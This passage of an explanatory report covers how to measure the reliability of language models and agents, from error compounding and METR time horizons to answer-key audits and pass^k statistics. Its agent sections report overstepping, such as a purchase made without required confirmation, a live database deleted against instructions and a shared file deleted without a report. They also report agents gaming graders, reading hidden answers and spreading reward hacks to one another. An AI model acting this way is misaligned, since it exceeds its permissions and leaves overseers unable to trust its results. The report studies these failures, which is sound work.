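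Combining signals from one model has brought little so far. Ding averaged the rankings from agreement, stated confidence and self-judgement on 50 questions. The combination ranked answers no better than agreement alone, although its scores were closer to the actual accuracy. Althoubi combined six signals, including agreement and answer length, and found no gain over agreement alone on question sets not used to train the combination. Mixing types of judge did not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) passed doubtful cases from a cheap specialized judge to a language model, but the two made many of the same mistakes.

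The two-model probe in the table is the clearest success, and most of its benefit probably comes from using a stronger second model. On repeated errors by a small Qwen model, a probe on that model scored 0.83, a probe on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, given the same answers, scored 0.87, and the two together scored 0.88.

Even a method with a good AUROC can require a lot of checking when errors are rare. A method that flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones has an AUROC of 0.8. If a business processes 10,000 egg orders and 100 are wrong, the method flags 80 wrong orders and 1,980 right ones. Staff would have to review all 2,060 to correct 80, and the other 20 wrong orders would still go out.

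## How do failures in a single prompt differ from failures of agents?

An agent takes many steps to finish a task, so a low error rate at each step can still make the whole task likely to fail. But an agent can notice a mistake and fix it before it finishes, which a model can't do once it has answered a single prompt. Tools prevent some errors of fact and arithmetic but cause others. Because agents act on files, accounts and databases, they can do damage that a written answer can't do by itself.

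### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose an agent does a café's weekly shopping in 50 steps, such as reading the stock list, looking up the price of eggs and filling in a delivery form. It gets each step right 98% of the time, and any mistake spoils the order. The chance of a correct order is then

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

A model with the same error rate would answer about 49 of 50 unrelated questions correctly. A mistake in one answer doesn't affect the others, while an agent that misreads the number of eggs at step 3 will order the wrong number of boxes at step 40. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, makes the same distinction on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it counts 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

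The figure of 36% assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake and that every step carries the same independent risk. Neither is likely to be true. If e is the error rate per step and r is the share of mistakes that the agent repairs, the chance of success over n steps becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

| Share of mistakes repaired | Unrepaired errors per step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 36% |
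| Half | 1% | 61% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 99% |

An agent has many chances to fix its mistakes, because it can see when a program crashes, a form rejects an entry or a total comes out absurdly high. Fixing them takes extra steps, which the formula leaves out, and some mistakes can't be fixed. If one mistake in ten can't be, the agent in this example can succeed at most about 90% of the time, even if it fixes all the others.

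An agent's overall success rate also depends on how its errors are spread across tasks. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on half of its 50-step tasks and has a 4% error rate per step on the other half. Its average is still 98% per step, but it completes all of the easier tasks and 13% of the harder ones, or about 56% overall. This is higher than the 36% it would complete with a 2% error rate per step on every task, because the mistakes fall on fewer tasks.

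### Evidence from long tasks

METR's main measure, the time horizon, allows a rough check of these assumptions. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR usually runs an agent six times on each of its software tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and reads off the task lengths at which predicted success is 50% and 80%.

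If an agent ran the same risk of an unrepaired mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, its 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). Repairing more mistakes would lengthen both horizons but leave this ratio unchanged. The table gives the values that *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page by Metavert, took from METR's data file in October 2026, and the ratios calculated from them.

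| Agent's model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

All six ratios are above 3.1. The agents start failing on shorter tasks than the simple formula predicts, but their success rate then falls more slowly. This would be expected if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, because hard tasks cause failures at short lengths and easy tasks keep the average success rate up at greater lengths.

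The ratios are weak evidence by themselves. METR (2026) cautioned in January that the 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% horizon, since both come from a curve with only two parameters. An agent that gets better at very hard tasks can have a shorter 80% horizon as a result. This may partly explain Claude Opus 4.6's ratio of 10.

METR's results for GPT-5 support the same conclusion and don't depend on the shape of the curve. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, six runs on the same task would have agreed only about 3% of the time. Agents' failures therefore cluster in particular tasks, just as single-prompt errors cluster in particular prompt families,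 and retrying helps with only some failures.

The horizons are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 61 hours. METR also treats its human completion times as exact, although some come from only a few attempts or from an estimate. In a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate was much more stable, and no version of the reanalysis changed the doubling time, which is about 129 days on METR's current fit, by as much as 10%.

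Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with those OpenAI and Google published for their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap could come from the extrapolation rather than the difference between tests and real work.

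METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would be closer to the standard people expect on simple questions. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. As a rough guide, the constant-risk formula converts GPT-5.4's 80% horizon of 54 minutes into a 99% horizon of about two and a half minutes.

### Conversations that go wrong early

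A conversation with several turns falls between a single prompt and an agent because the model has no tools but has to build on its own earlier replies.

Suppose Nadia first writes, "I need 20 eggs. How many boxes is that?" The model assumes boxes of 12 and answers "two". She then adds that her shop sells boxes of six. The context now contains all the information in the original egg question, plus a wrong answer. The model may correct its answer to "four" or defend "two".

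In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Performance was on average 39% lower when the models received the instructions over several turns than when they received everything in one message. The models lost some of their ability and much of their reliability. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover".

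That is evidence against relying on models to recover from their mistakes, at least those available in early 2025. Agents may do better because they often get a clear sign that something has gone wrong. An agent that enters a wrong product code sees an error message, for example, while nobody tells the model in the egg conversation that it guessed the box size.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance drops but argue that this is because the model misunderstands what the user wants, not because it lacks the ability to do the task. A method based on this idea considerably reduced the drop in a range of models. The two accounts can be reconciled. A model that answers "two" has misunderstood Nadia, and if it sticks to that answer after she explains, it is also unreliable.

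A single-turn score overstates how well a model will do when people explain what they need over several messages. A user whose conversation has gone wrong can put all the details into one new message, which turns the task back into a single-turn prompt.

### What tools fix and what they add

A calculator helps a model avoid slips in arithmetic, and a search engine lets it look up facts it never learned. On the egg question, a calculator always returns 3.33 for 20 divided by six. The model still has to decide to divide, enter the right numbers and realize that 3.33 means four boxes, so a model that wrongly rounds down will make the same mistake with a calculator.

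Search can supply a missing fact, but it can also introduce an error. If the agent looks up how many eggs a box holds, it may open the page of a different shop, where boxes hold ten, and order two boxes. It may also find the right page but read the price per egg as the price per box. A model without search might avoid both mistakes, though it might invent the box size.

*HalluHard* (2026) measures how much search helps with facts. Each of its 950 questions on law, research, medicine and programming starts a conversation of several turns. The models have to cite sources, and a judge with web access reads each source in full, including PDFs, so it can catch a real reference that doesn't support the claim attached to it.

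Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in just over 30% with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search also hallucinated in around 30% of cases. The overall rates don't show how many of the errors made with search came from bad retrieval, misreading or plain invention. The rates are high because the questions are meant to be hard and early mistakes can carry over into later turns, so they don't show how often a current model with search gets a simple fact wrong.

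Agents do much better when a tool visibly fails. Rabanser and colleagues made tools return errors with a probability of 20%, and in a separate test they changed the names and formats of the data that the tools returned. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which updates their results, 11 of the 15 agents kept at least 97% of their accuracy despite the faults. When the researchers reworded the task instead, the agents kept only 76% to 96%. An agent can try again when it gets an error message, but a page with the wrong box size doesn't come with one, and these tests don't cover that kind of error.

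### Failures that only an agent can cause

A wrong answer to the egg question does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent can act on it immediately. Rabanser and colleagues recount how Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist for *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. The agent bought some for $31.43 without asking for the required confirmation. In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

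In the egg purchase, the agent exceeded its authority. It may have found good eggs, and a grader who checked only the eggs would have marked the task a success. A single-prompt test can check whether a model follows a rule about its answer, such as a ban on a word, but not whether the model stays within its permissions, because the test doesn't grant it any.

Agents can also cheat on grading in ways that a model answering a single prompt can't. A model answering a single prompt can exploit a scoring rule by guessing, but an agent can sometimes open the answer key or alter the program that grades its work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts it as cheating when a model leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit.

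The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for agents in December 2026. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

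The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Faisal, and InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
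| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Like average accuracy, these rates don't show whether a model cheats on every run of a few scenarios or occasionally on all of them.

Cheating also makes other measurements of agents less trustworthy. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Grading errors on single prompts rarely leave a result uncertain by a factor of more than 20.

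METR's measurement problems are not limited to one model. METR warns on its page that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR tracks are "getting harder to measure".

When several agents work together, one agent's cheating can spread to the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer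 had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. On that problem, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. These agents' failures were not independent, so a majority vote among agents that share a record could be much less useful than a vote among separate runs of a single prompt.

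Some harm from agents can't be undone, and how often it happens in real use is unknown. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. A language model classified 622 of them as destructive actions and 237 as unauthorized access, and rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people seldom post about runs in which nothing went wrong, so the collection is useful for finding out what kinds of failure are possible but not for estimating a failure rate.

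### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues defined 12 measures, in four groups, to assess more than an agent's success rate. They borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. Half of the measures have a close counterpart in single-prompt testing.

| Group | Measures | Close counterpart for a single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome across runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time | Outcome, cost and time |
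| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail; when data formats change; when the request has new wording | New wording |
| Predictability | Calibration; AUROC of stated confidence; Brier score | All three |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the harm when violations occur | None |

The researchers applied the measures to two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent acts as a customer service representative who talks to simulated customers and changes bookings or issues refunds. The agents attempted each task five times, and the researchers also tested five rewordings of each task.

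Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, with τ-bench. The measure suits customer service because an airline can't process a refund several times and keep only the correct result. An agent that handles a request correctly 80% of the time has a pass^5 of about 33%, so if five customers make that request, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one gets the wrong result.

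In the final version of their paper, which covers 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues repeat their main finding that accuracy has improved much faster than reliability. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA these two were no more reliable than their predecessors. On τ-bench, reliability improved slightly.

The gains in reliability look small partly because the researchers' overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. They report safety separately because an average would hide a rare disaster. On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate agent succeeds on 17% of tasks and scores 0.69 for overall reliability, while the most accurate succeeds on 80% and scores 0.85. The weaker agent already scores 0.92 for robustness, which leaves little room for improvement. Predictability differs far more between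 the two, at 0.43 and 0.81. Consistency is the most disappointing measure, at 0.72 for the weaker agent and 0.77 for the stronger.

Consistency here means something different from reliability on a single prompt. An agent that fails a task on all five runs counts as perfectly consistent, just like one that succeeds on all five. The least accurate agent therefore scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, close to the most accurate agent's 0.85. The researchers designed the measure to separate consistency from ability, but a company choosing an agent would also need pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds on all k runs.

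The preprint's figures for this measure are wrong. Its formula overestimated the variation between runs, so any task with mixed results scored zero, whether the agent succeeded four times out of five or three. The corrected formula, where p is the share of runs that succeed, is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Four successes out of five now score 0.36 and three out of five score 0.04. The correction did not change the overall conclusion.

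Faults in the benchmarks also affected the results. Another team had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Without the faulty tasks, the agents' calibration improved noticeably, because confident, correct agents no longer lost marks to wrong answer keys. On GAIA, the researchers found that agents could get the answers from a file on the test computer or from websites hosting copies of the benchmark, and many had gone straight to such a site. The final version blocks these routes. Answers to a single-prompt test can also leak, but only before or during training, while an agent can look them up during the test.

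### Does reliability on single prompts predict reliability as an agent?

None of the main benchmarks measures both single-prompt and agent failures, so their results can't show how the two differ. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't test agents, and GAIA, τ-bench and METR's tasks have no single-prompt version. Until someone gives the same models both kinds of test, a company should not assume that a model that scores well on one will do well on the other.

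The published rankings on Humanity's First Exam and Gray Swan's cheating test agree only in part. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on the exam and cheats least, but Gemini 4 Neon scores higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on the exam and cheats about twice as often. Cheating is only one way an agent can fail, and a few models are far too small a sample to establish a correlation.

Failures in a single prompt and failures of agents are probably connected to some extent, because an agent's steps include reading, counting and arithmetic. A model that makes mistakes in these in a single prompt will also make them in the middle of a task. The most common rule violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. An agent that works from screenshots has to judge where things are in an image, and errors in this judgment caused 31% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam.

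The connection may still be weak among the best models. Their single-answer results on the exam differ by only a percentage point or two, and differences in their ability to notice and repair mistakes could easily outweigh that. Model size may also affect reliability differently in single prompts and in agents. Hägele and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models made fewer intermittent errors on easy questions. In the agent tests by Rabanser and colleagues, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same family. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

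A direct test could take the steps from recorded agent runs and give the model each step as a single prompt, many times. Multiplying the steps' success rates would predict how often the agent should finish the task if it never repaired a mistake and its mistakes were independent. Suppose the prediction for the café's shopping is 36%. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time, it must be repairing many of its mistakes. If it succeeds only 20% of the time, something about working through the whole task, such as the longer context or its own earlier output, is making the steps less reliable.

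## How should a reliability test be built and scored?

A reliability test needs many different questions, an answer key that people have checked, and several runs under the same settings. Rarer errors take more questions to rule out. A tester needs about 300 independent trials without a failure to show that a model fails on fewer than 1% of requests, and about 3,000 to show that it fails on fewer than 0.1%.

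### Choosing the tasks and the tolerable error rate

The tester first writes down which requests the test covers. For an egg seller, these might be typed orders for 1 to 500 eggs in boxes of 6, 10 or 12, to which the model has to reply with the number of boxes. Photographs of handwritten orders would need a separate test, because reading an image adds its own errors.

The next step is to decide how many errors the business can tolerate. If it handles 10,000 orders a day and its staff have time to correct ten, the limit is 0.1%. The tester should set this limit before seeing any results, because it determines how large the test has to be. A tester who has already seen the results could also too easily pick a limit that the model meets.

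Most public benchmarks are little help at this level. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) describes their typical life cycle. Models score below 50% on a new benchmark, then improve until scores level off at around 90–95%. Developers then blame the remaining errors on faulty questions and move on to something harder. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, scores rose from about 34% in 2021 to almost 97%, and some companies stopped reporting them. Developers therefore tend to abandon a benchmark just when it could start to measure reliability.

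### Writing variants

Each seed prompt needs variants that could expose different mistakes in the same skill. For the egg question, one useful variant uses 24 eggs, which fill four boxes exactly. A model that always rounds up after a division might answer "five".

Vendrow and colleagues found that an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up answers that were already whole numbers. In one problem, 4,422 students needed buses with six seats each. The model correctly calculated 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, then rounded up to 738. The researchers wrote a program to generate similar problems, and the model made this error 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number. They confirmed another pattern in the same way. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

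The variants in a family should include cases where the usual shortcut gives the wrong answer. If every order leaves a remainder, no number of variants will reveal the rounding error.

A program can also calculate the right answer to each numerical variant. Programs generated all three logic benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues checked. The team found no faults in two of them but had to drop nine of the 200 questions in the third, which was about counting objects. A question can be unclear even when its answer is calculated correctly, so people should read the variants as well as the seeds.

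### Checking the answer key

A wrong answer in the key makes a correct model appear to have a systematic error. Vendrow and colleagues searched for such faults in 3,662 questions from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave the questions to several leading models and read every question that at least one model answered differently from the key. They corrected wrong answers in the key and dropped questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. For the one benchmark with pictures, they relabeled every question.

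The researchers call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, meaning that a reliable model should be able to score 100%. They dropped 352 of the 600 questions in the picture benchmark. In the other fourteen benchmarks, they dropped 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected the answers to another 26, so about 11% had been faulty. This left 3,000 questions in total. One faulty problem mentioned 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, but the answer key listed 2. Another began with ten cattle stalls and later referred to twenty.

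The table shows seven of the benchmarks. The last two columns give the average number of errors per model.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Dropped | Corrected | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| MMLU (high school mathematics) | 270 | 2 | 0 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
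| TabFact (statements about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 17.3 | 4.3 |
| HotpotQA (reading comprehension) | 250 | 66 | 6 | 26.4 | 2.3 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

On eight of the fourteen text benchmarks, faulty questions caused more than half of the apparent errors. (The paper's introduction puts GSM8K's fault rate at 5%, but 27 faults in 300 questions is 9%.)

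Models still made real mistakes after the cleaning. Each of the 24 models tested, all available in January 2025, made at least one mistake on the 274 remaining GSM8K problems, though most made none on the simplest arithmetic. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". "It" is the coffee, but most of the models chose the pen. These models are now old, so their error rates are out of date, but the audit shows that a score of 95% can hide both errors in the answer key and a real weakness in the model.

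The method misses a faulty question if every model gives the answer in the key. Human checks can introduce mistakes too. The MMLU set shared 100 questions with MMLU-Redux, an audit by 14 experts, and the two audits disagreed on only one. According to Vendrow and colleagues, an MMLU-Redux expert had replaced that question's correct answer with a wrong one. Newer tests have similar problems. In τ-bench, the customer service benchmark for agents, 24 of the 50 airline tasks had errors.

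Errors in the answer key lower scores more when prompts are scored in families. If the key is wrong for 1% of prompts, spread at random, about 4% of four-prompt families contain at least one of those prompts, so even a perfect model would score about 96% on family pass^4. If the key were wrong for 9% of prompts, a perfect model would score about 69%.

### Fixing the settings

The same model can get very different scores in different setups. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with standard software that lets the model keep notes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with a different setup, called a provider adapter. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure (EconoTimes, 2026). The software around a model matters more in such puzzles than in a single-turn prompt, but reasoning effort and the system prompt can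 change a single-turn score too.

The tester should use the settings the model will have in use and keep them the same throughout. Scale Labs tests models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, at a temperature of zero where the model allows it. A temperature of zero makes results easier to repeat, but it would be a poor choice for measuring the reliability of a product that runs at a temperature of 1, because it removes most of the variation that users would see.

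Grading rules are part of the test's settings. The tester has to decide in advance whether "four boxes" and "4" both count as correct and whether a blank reply is an error. If the test allows "I don't know", the tester also has to set the penalty for a wrong answer beforehand. If a second model grades the answers, its exact version matters. Scale Labs identifies its judge as o3-mini-2025-01-31, so others can use the same one.

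Vendrow and colleagues tried several prompts to find one that did not cause formatting errors. This is reasonable if the tester tries the prompts on questions that won't count towards the score. Using the scored questions to adjust the prompt would make the model look more reliable than it is.

### Estimating pass^k from repeated runs

Suppose a tester runs a prompt n times, gets c correct answers, and wants to estimate the chance that k runs would all be correct. Raising c/n to the power k overestimates this chance on average. For example, if a model gets a prompt right 90% of the time, the true chance that four runs are all correct (pass^4) is 65.6%, but this method gives an average estimate of 72.3% from six runs.

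A better method is to consider every way of picking k runs from the n:

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k runs from n, and C(c,k) is the number of those selections in which every run is correct. C(c,k) is zero if fewer than k runs are correct. If the runs are independent and each is correct with probability p, any given selection is entirely correct with probability p^k. The estimator is the fraction of selections that are entirely correct, so its expected value is also p^k and it is unbiased.

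Six runs with k = 4 give 15 possible selections. The table compares the result with pass@4, which is calculated as 1 − C(n − c,k)/C(n,k).

| Correct runs out of six | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5/15 = 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/15 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 14/15 |
| 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With six runs, one miss lowers a prompt's estimated pass^4 from 1 to 1/3, so an unbiased estimate for a single prompt can still be very uncertain. If each run succeeds with probability 0.9, the estimate's standard deviation is about 38 percentage points with six runs and 22 with sixteen.

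*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends at least two to four times k runs for a stable estimate of pass@k. The same advice fits pass^k, because the chance that all k runs are right is one minus the chance that at least one is wrong. For k = 4, this means at least eight to sixteen runs, but Humanity's First Exam used six. Having too few runs matters less on easy questions, because a prompt that the model always gets right adds no noise to the average.

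The formulas also require each run to be an independent draw from the model's possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes counting several checks on one program as several attempts. In the neon-sign prompt from Humanity's First Exam, the equivalent would be counting five colors in one answer as five runs. The assumption also fails if the server returns a stored reply or the company updates the model during the test.

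Reporting scores at several values of k can reveal differences between models that a single value would miss. On *FinancialAuditBench*, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 both passed 29% of single runs, but GLM-5.2 passed all eight runs on 16% of tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on almost none.

### Combining prompts into a family score

To pass a family on Humanity's First Exam, a model needs 16 correct answers, four on each of four prompts, but each prompt was run six times. Faisal reports both figures but not the formula that connects them. The natural method is to calculate pass^4 for each prompt and multiply the four results. A family with one miss in its 24 runs would then score 1/3. A family with two misses would score 1/9 if they were on different prompts and 1/15 if they were on the same prompt.

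The published scores include partial credit. With all-or-nothing marking, every score would equal a whole number of families out of 136. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% does not, because 125 families would be 91.9% and 126 would be 92.6%. The scores of Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 and the weakest model don't match a whole number of families either.

Astra's errors cluster in certain families. If they had been spread evenly, its family score would have been only 0.978^16, or about 70%. The multiplication rule allows a rough estimate of how strongly they cluster. One miss removes two thirds of a family's credit, and a family can lose at most all of it. Astra lost 7.6% of the total credit, or the full credit of about 10.3 families, so it must have made errors in 11 to 15 families. It gave about 72 wrong answers in those families, failing 20% to 27% of its runs there, and got all 24 answers right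 in each of the other 121 or more.

A company that identifies those few kinds of task can send them to a person, but it couldn't do this if a 2.2% error rate were spread across all tasks.

### Confidence intervals for clustered errors

If Astra's 3,264 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its single-answer score would run from about 97.3% to 98.3%. But a model that fails one run in a weak family is likely to fail others there, so each additional answer adds less information. If the 72 errors were split evenly among 13 families, the interval would be 96.7% to 98.9%, more than twice as wide. The 3,264 answers would then give only as much precision as about 640 independent ones.

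Google DeepMind deals with this by resampling whole families, according to Rojas. This method, called a family-clustered bootstrap, works as follows:

1. Pick 136 families at random from the original 136, returning each one before the next pick. Some families will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Average the scores of the chosen families.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

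The resulting interval estimates how much the score might have changed if the researchers had written different families. Resampling single answers instead would treat related errors as independent and make the interval too narrow.

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) applies the same principle to tasks that don't come in families. It scores each task, averages the scores, and calculates error bars from the differences between tasks rather than between runs of one task. Dependence between tasks doesn't bias the average over a fixed benchmark, as *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) proves for a similar estimator.

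For Astra's family score of 92.4%, a rough calculation gives an interval of 88% to 97%. The calculation counts each family as either passed or failed, so the true interval is probably a little narrower. Gemini 4 Carbon's 80.5% is clearly lower. The half-point difference between Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on single answers is less certain. To compare two models, the tester should resample the difference between their scores on the same families, so that both get the same mix of easy and hard families.

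Writing more families usually narrows these intervals more than adding runs does. With 24 runs of each prompt instead of six, the same number of answers would cover only 34 families, and the rough margin of error around 92.4% would double from about 4.5 to 9 percentage points.

### The rule of three

Resampling doesn't give a useful confidence interval when a model makes no errors. The five best models scored 100% on family pass@4, and every resample of perfect scores is also perfect, so the interval would have no width. The rule of three gives a more realistic upper limit on the error rate.

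If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of N successes in a row is (1 − p)^N. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that reduces this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. A model with an error rate above 1% would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. For the 136 families with perfect pass@4 scores, the bound is 2.2%.

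A short test can miss a low error rate. On one of the simplest arithmetic benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned, 22 of 24 models answered all 100 questions correctly. By the rule, their error rates on such questions could still have been as high as 3%.

If the model does make a mistake, the test has to be longer to support the same limit.

| Failures | Approximate upper bound | Trials needed for a limit of 1% | Trials needed for a limit of 0.1% |
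|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 630 | 6,300 |

The tester has to choose the number of trials in advance. If they plan 300 trials but extend the test to 475 after one failure, a model with a true error rate of 1% has two chances to pass and will do so about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

Repeated runs of one prompt do not count as new trials here. If the model answers the 20-egg question correctly 300 times, its error rate on that question is probably below 1%, but it might still fail every time on orders of 24 eggs. Ten different orders with 30 runs each are not much better. A model that always fails on 5% of orders would have a 60% chance of passing all 300 runs, because the ten orders might include none that it fails. With 300 different orders, that chance is practically zero.

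To estimate how often real orders go wrong, it's best to use the available runs on different orders drawn at random, with one run each. Running a smaller set of prompts many times can then show whether the errors are systematic or intermittent.

The same rule applies to errors in the answer key. After checking the questions on which models disagreed, the tester can check a random sample of the rest. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, probably fewer than about 1% of the unchecked answers are wrong.

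### Private or public questions?

Google DeepMind keeps most of its test private so that companies cannot train on the answers, and it runs the test without internet access. But a tester has to send each prompt to the company that runs the model, and that company could in principle store it. Google DeepMind also competes in its own ranking, so outsiders have to trust that it keeps the private prompts out of its training data. Two OpenAI models rank above Google's best, which is some reassurance but doesn't prove that Google keeps the prompts out.

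Publishing a test's questions lets other people find its mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues could clean fifteen benchmarks because the questions and answers were available to them, but nobody outside Google can do the same for most of Humanity's First Exam.

Releasing some of the questions is a reasonable compromise. It also helps detect leaks, since a model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones may have trained on the public ones. However, the exam's 112 public prompts are equivalent to only 28 families, so the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points for a family score like Astra's and 15 for one like Gemini 4 Carbon's. Comparing the two sets would therefore reveal only a large leak. Scale Labs also has a private set for Humanity's Last Exam but reports no model results on it, so its leaderboard doesn't allow this comparison.

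A business that tests models for its own use can avoid much of the problem by writing new questions. For questions about egg orders, a program can produce new numbers and wording for every test.

### Hard questions or ordinary ones?

Testers can choose questions that models have failed, as Kelly and colleagues did, or take a random sample of real requests. Failure-prone questions are better for comparing models and finding weaknesses, because a modest number produces enough errors to study. Only the random sample shows how often users will get a wrong answer. But most real requests are easy, so the sample has to be large, and someone has to work out the correct answer to each one.

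It is possible to combine the two by testing difficult requests more heavily and then weighting the results by how common each type is. If photographs make up 5% of the orders, and the model gets 4% of those and 0.1% of typed orders wrong, the overall error rate is

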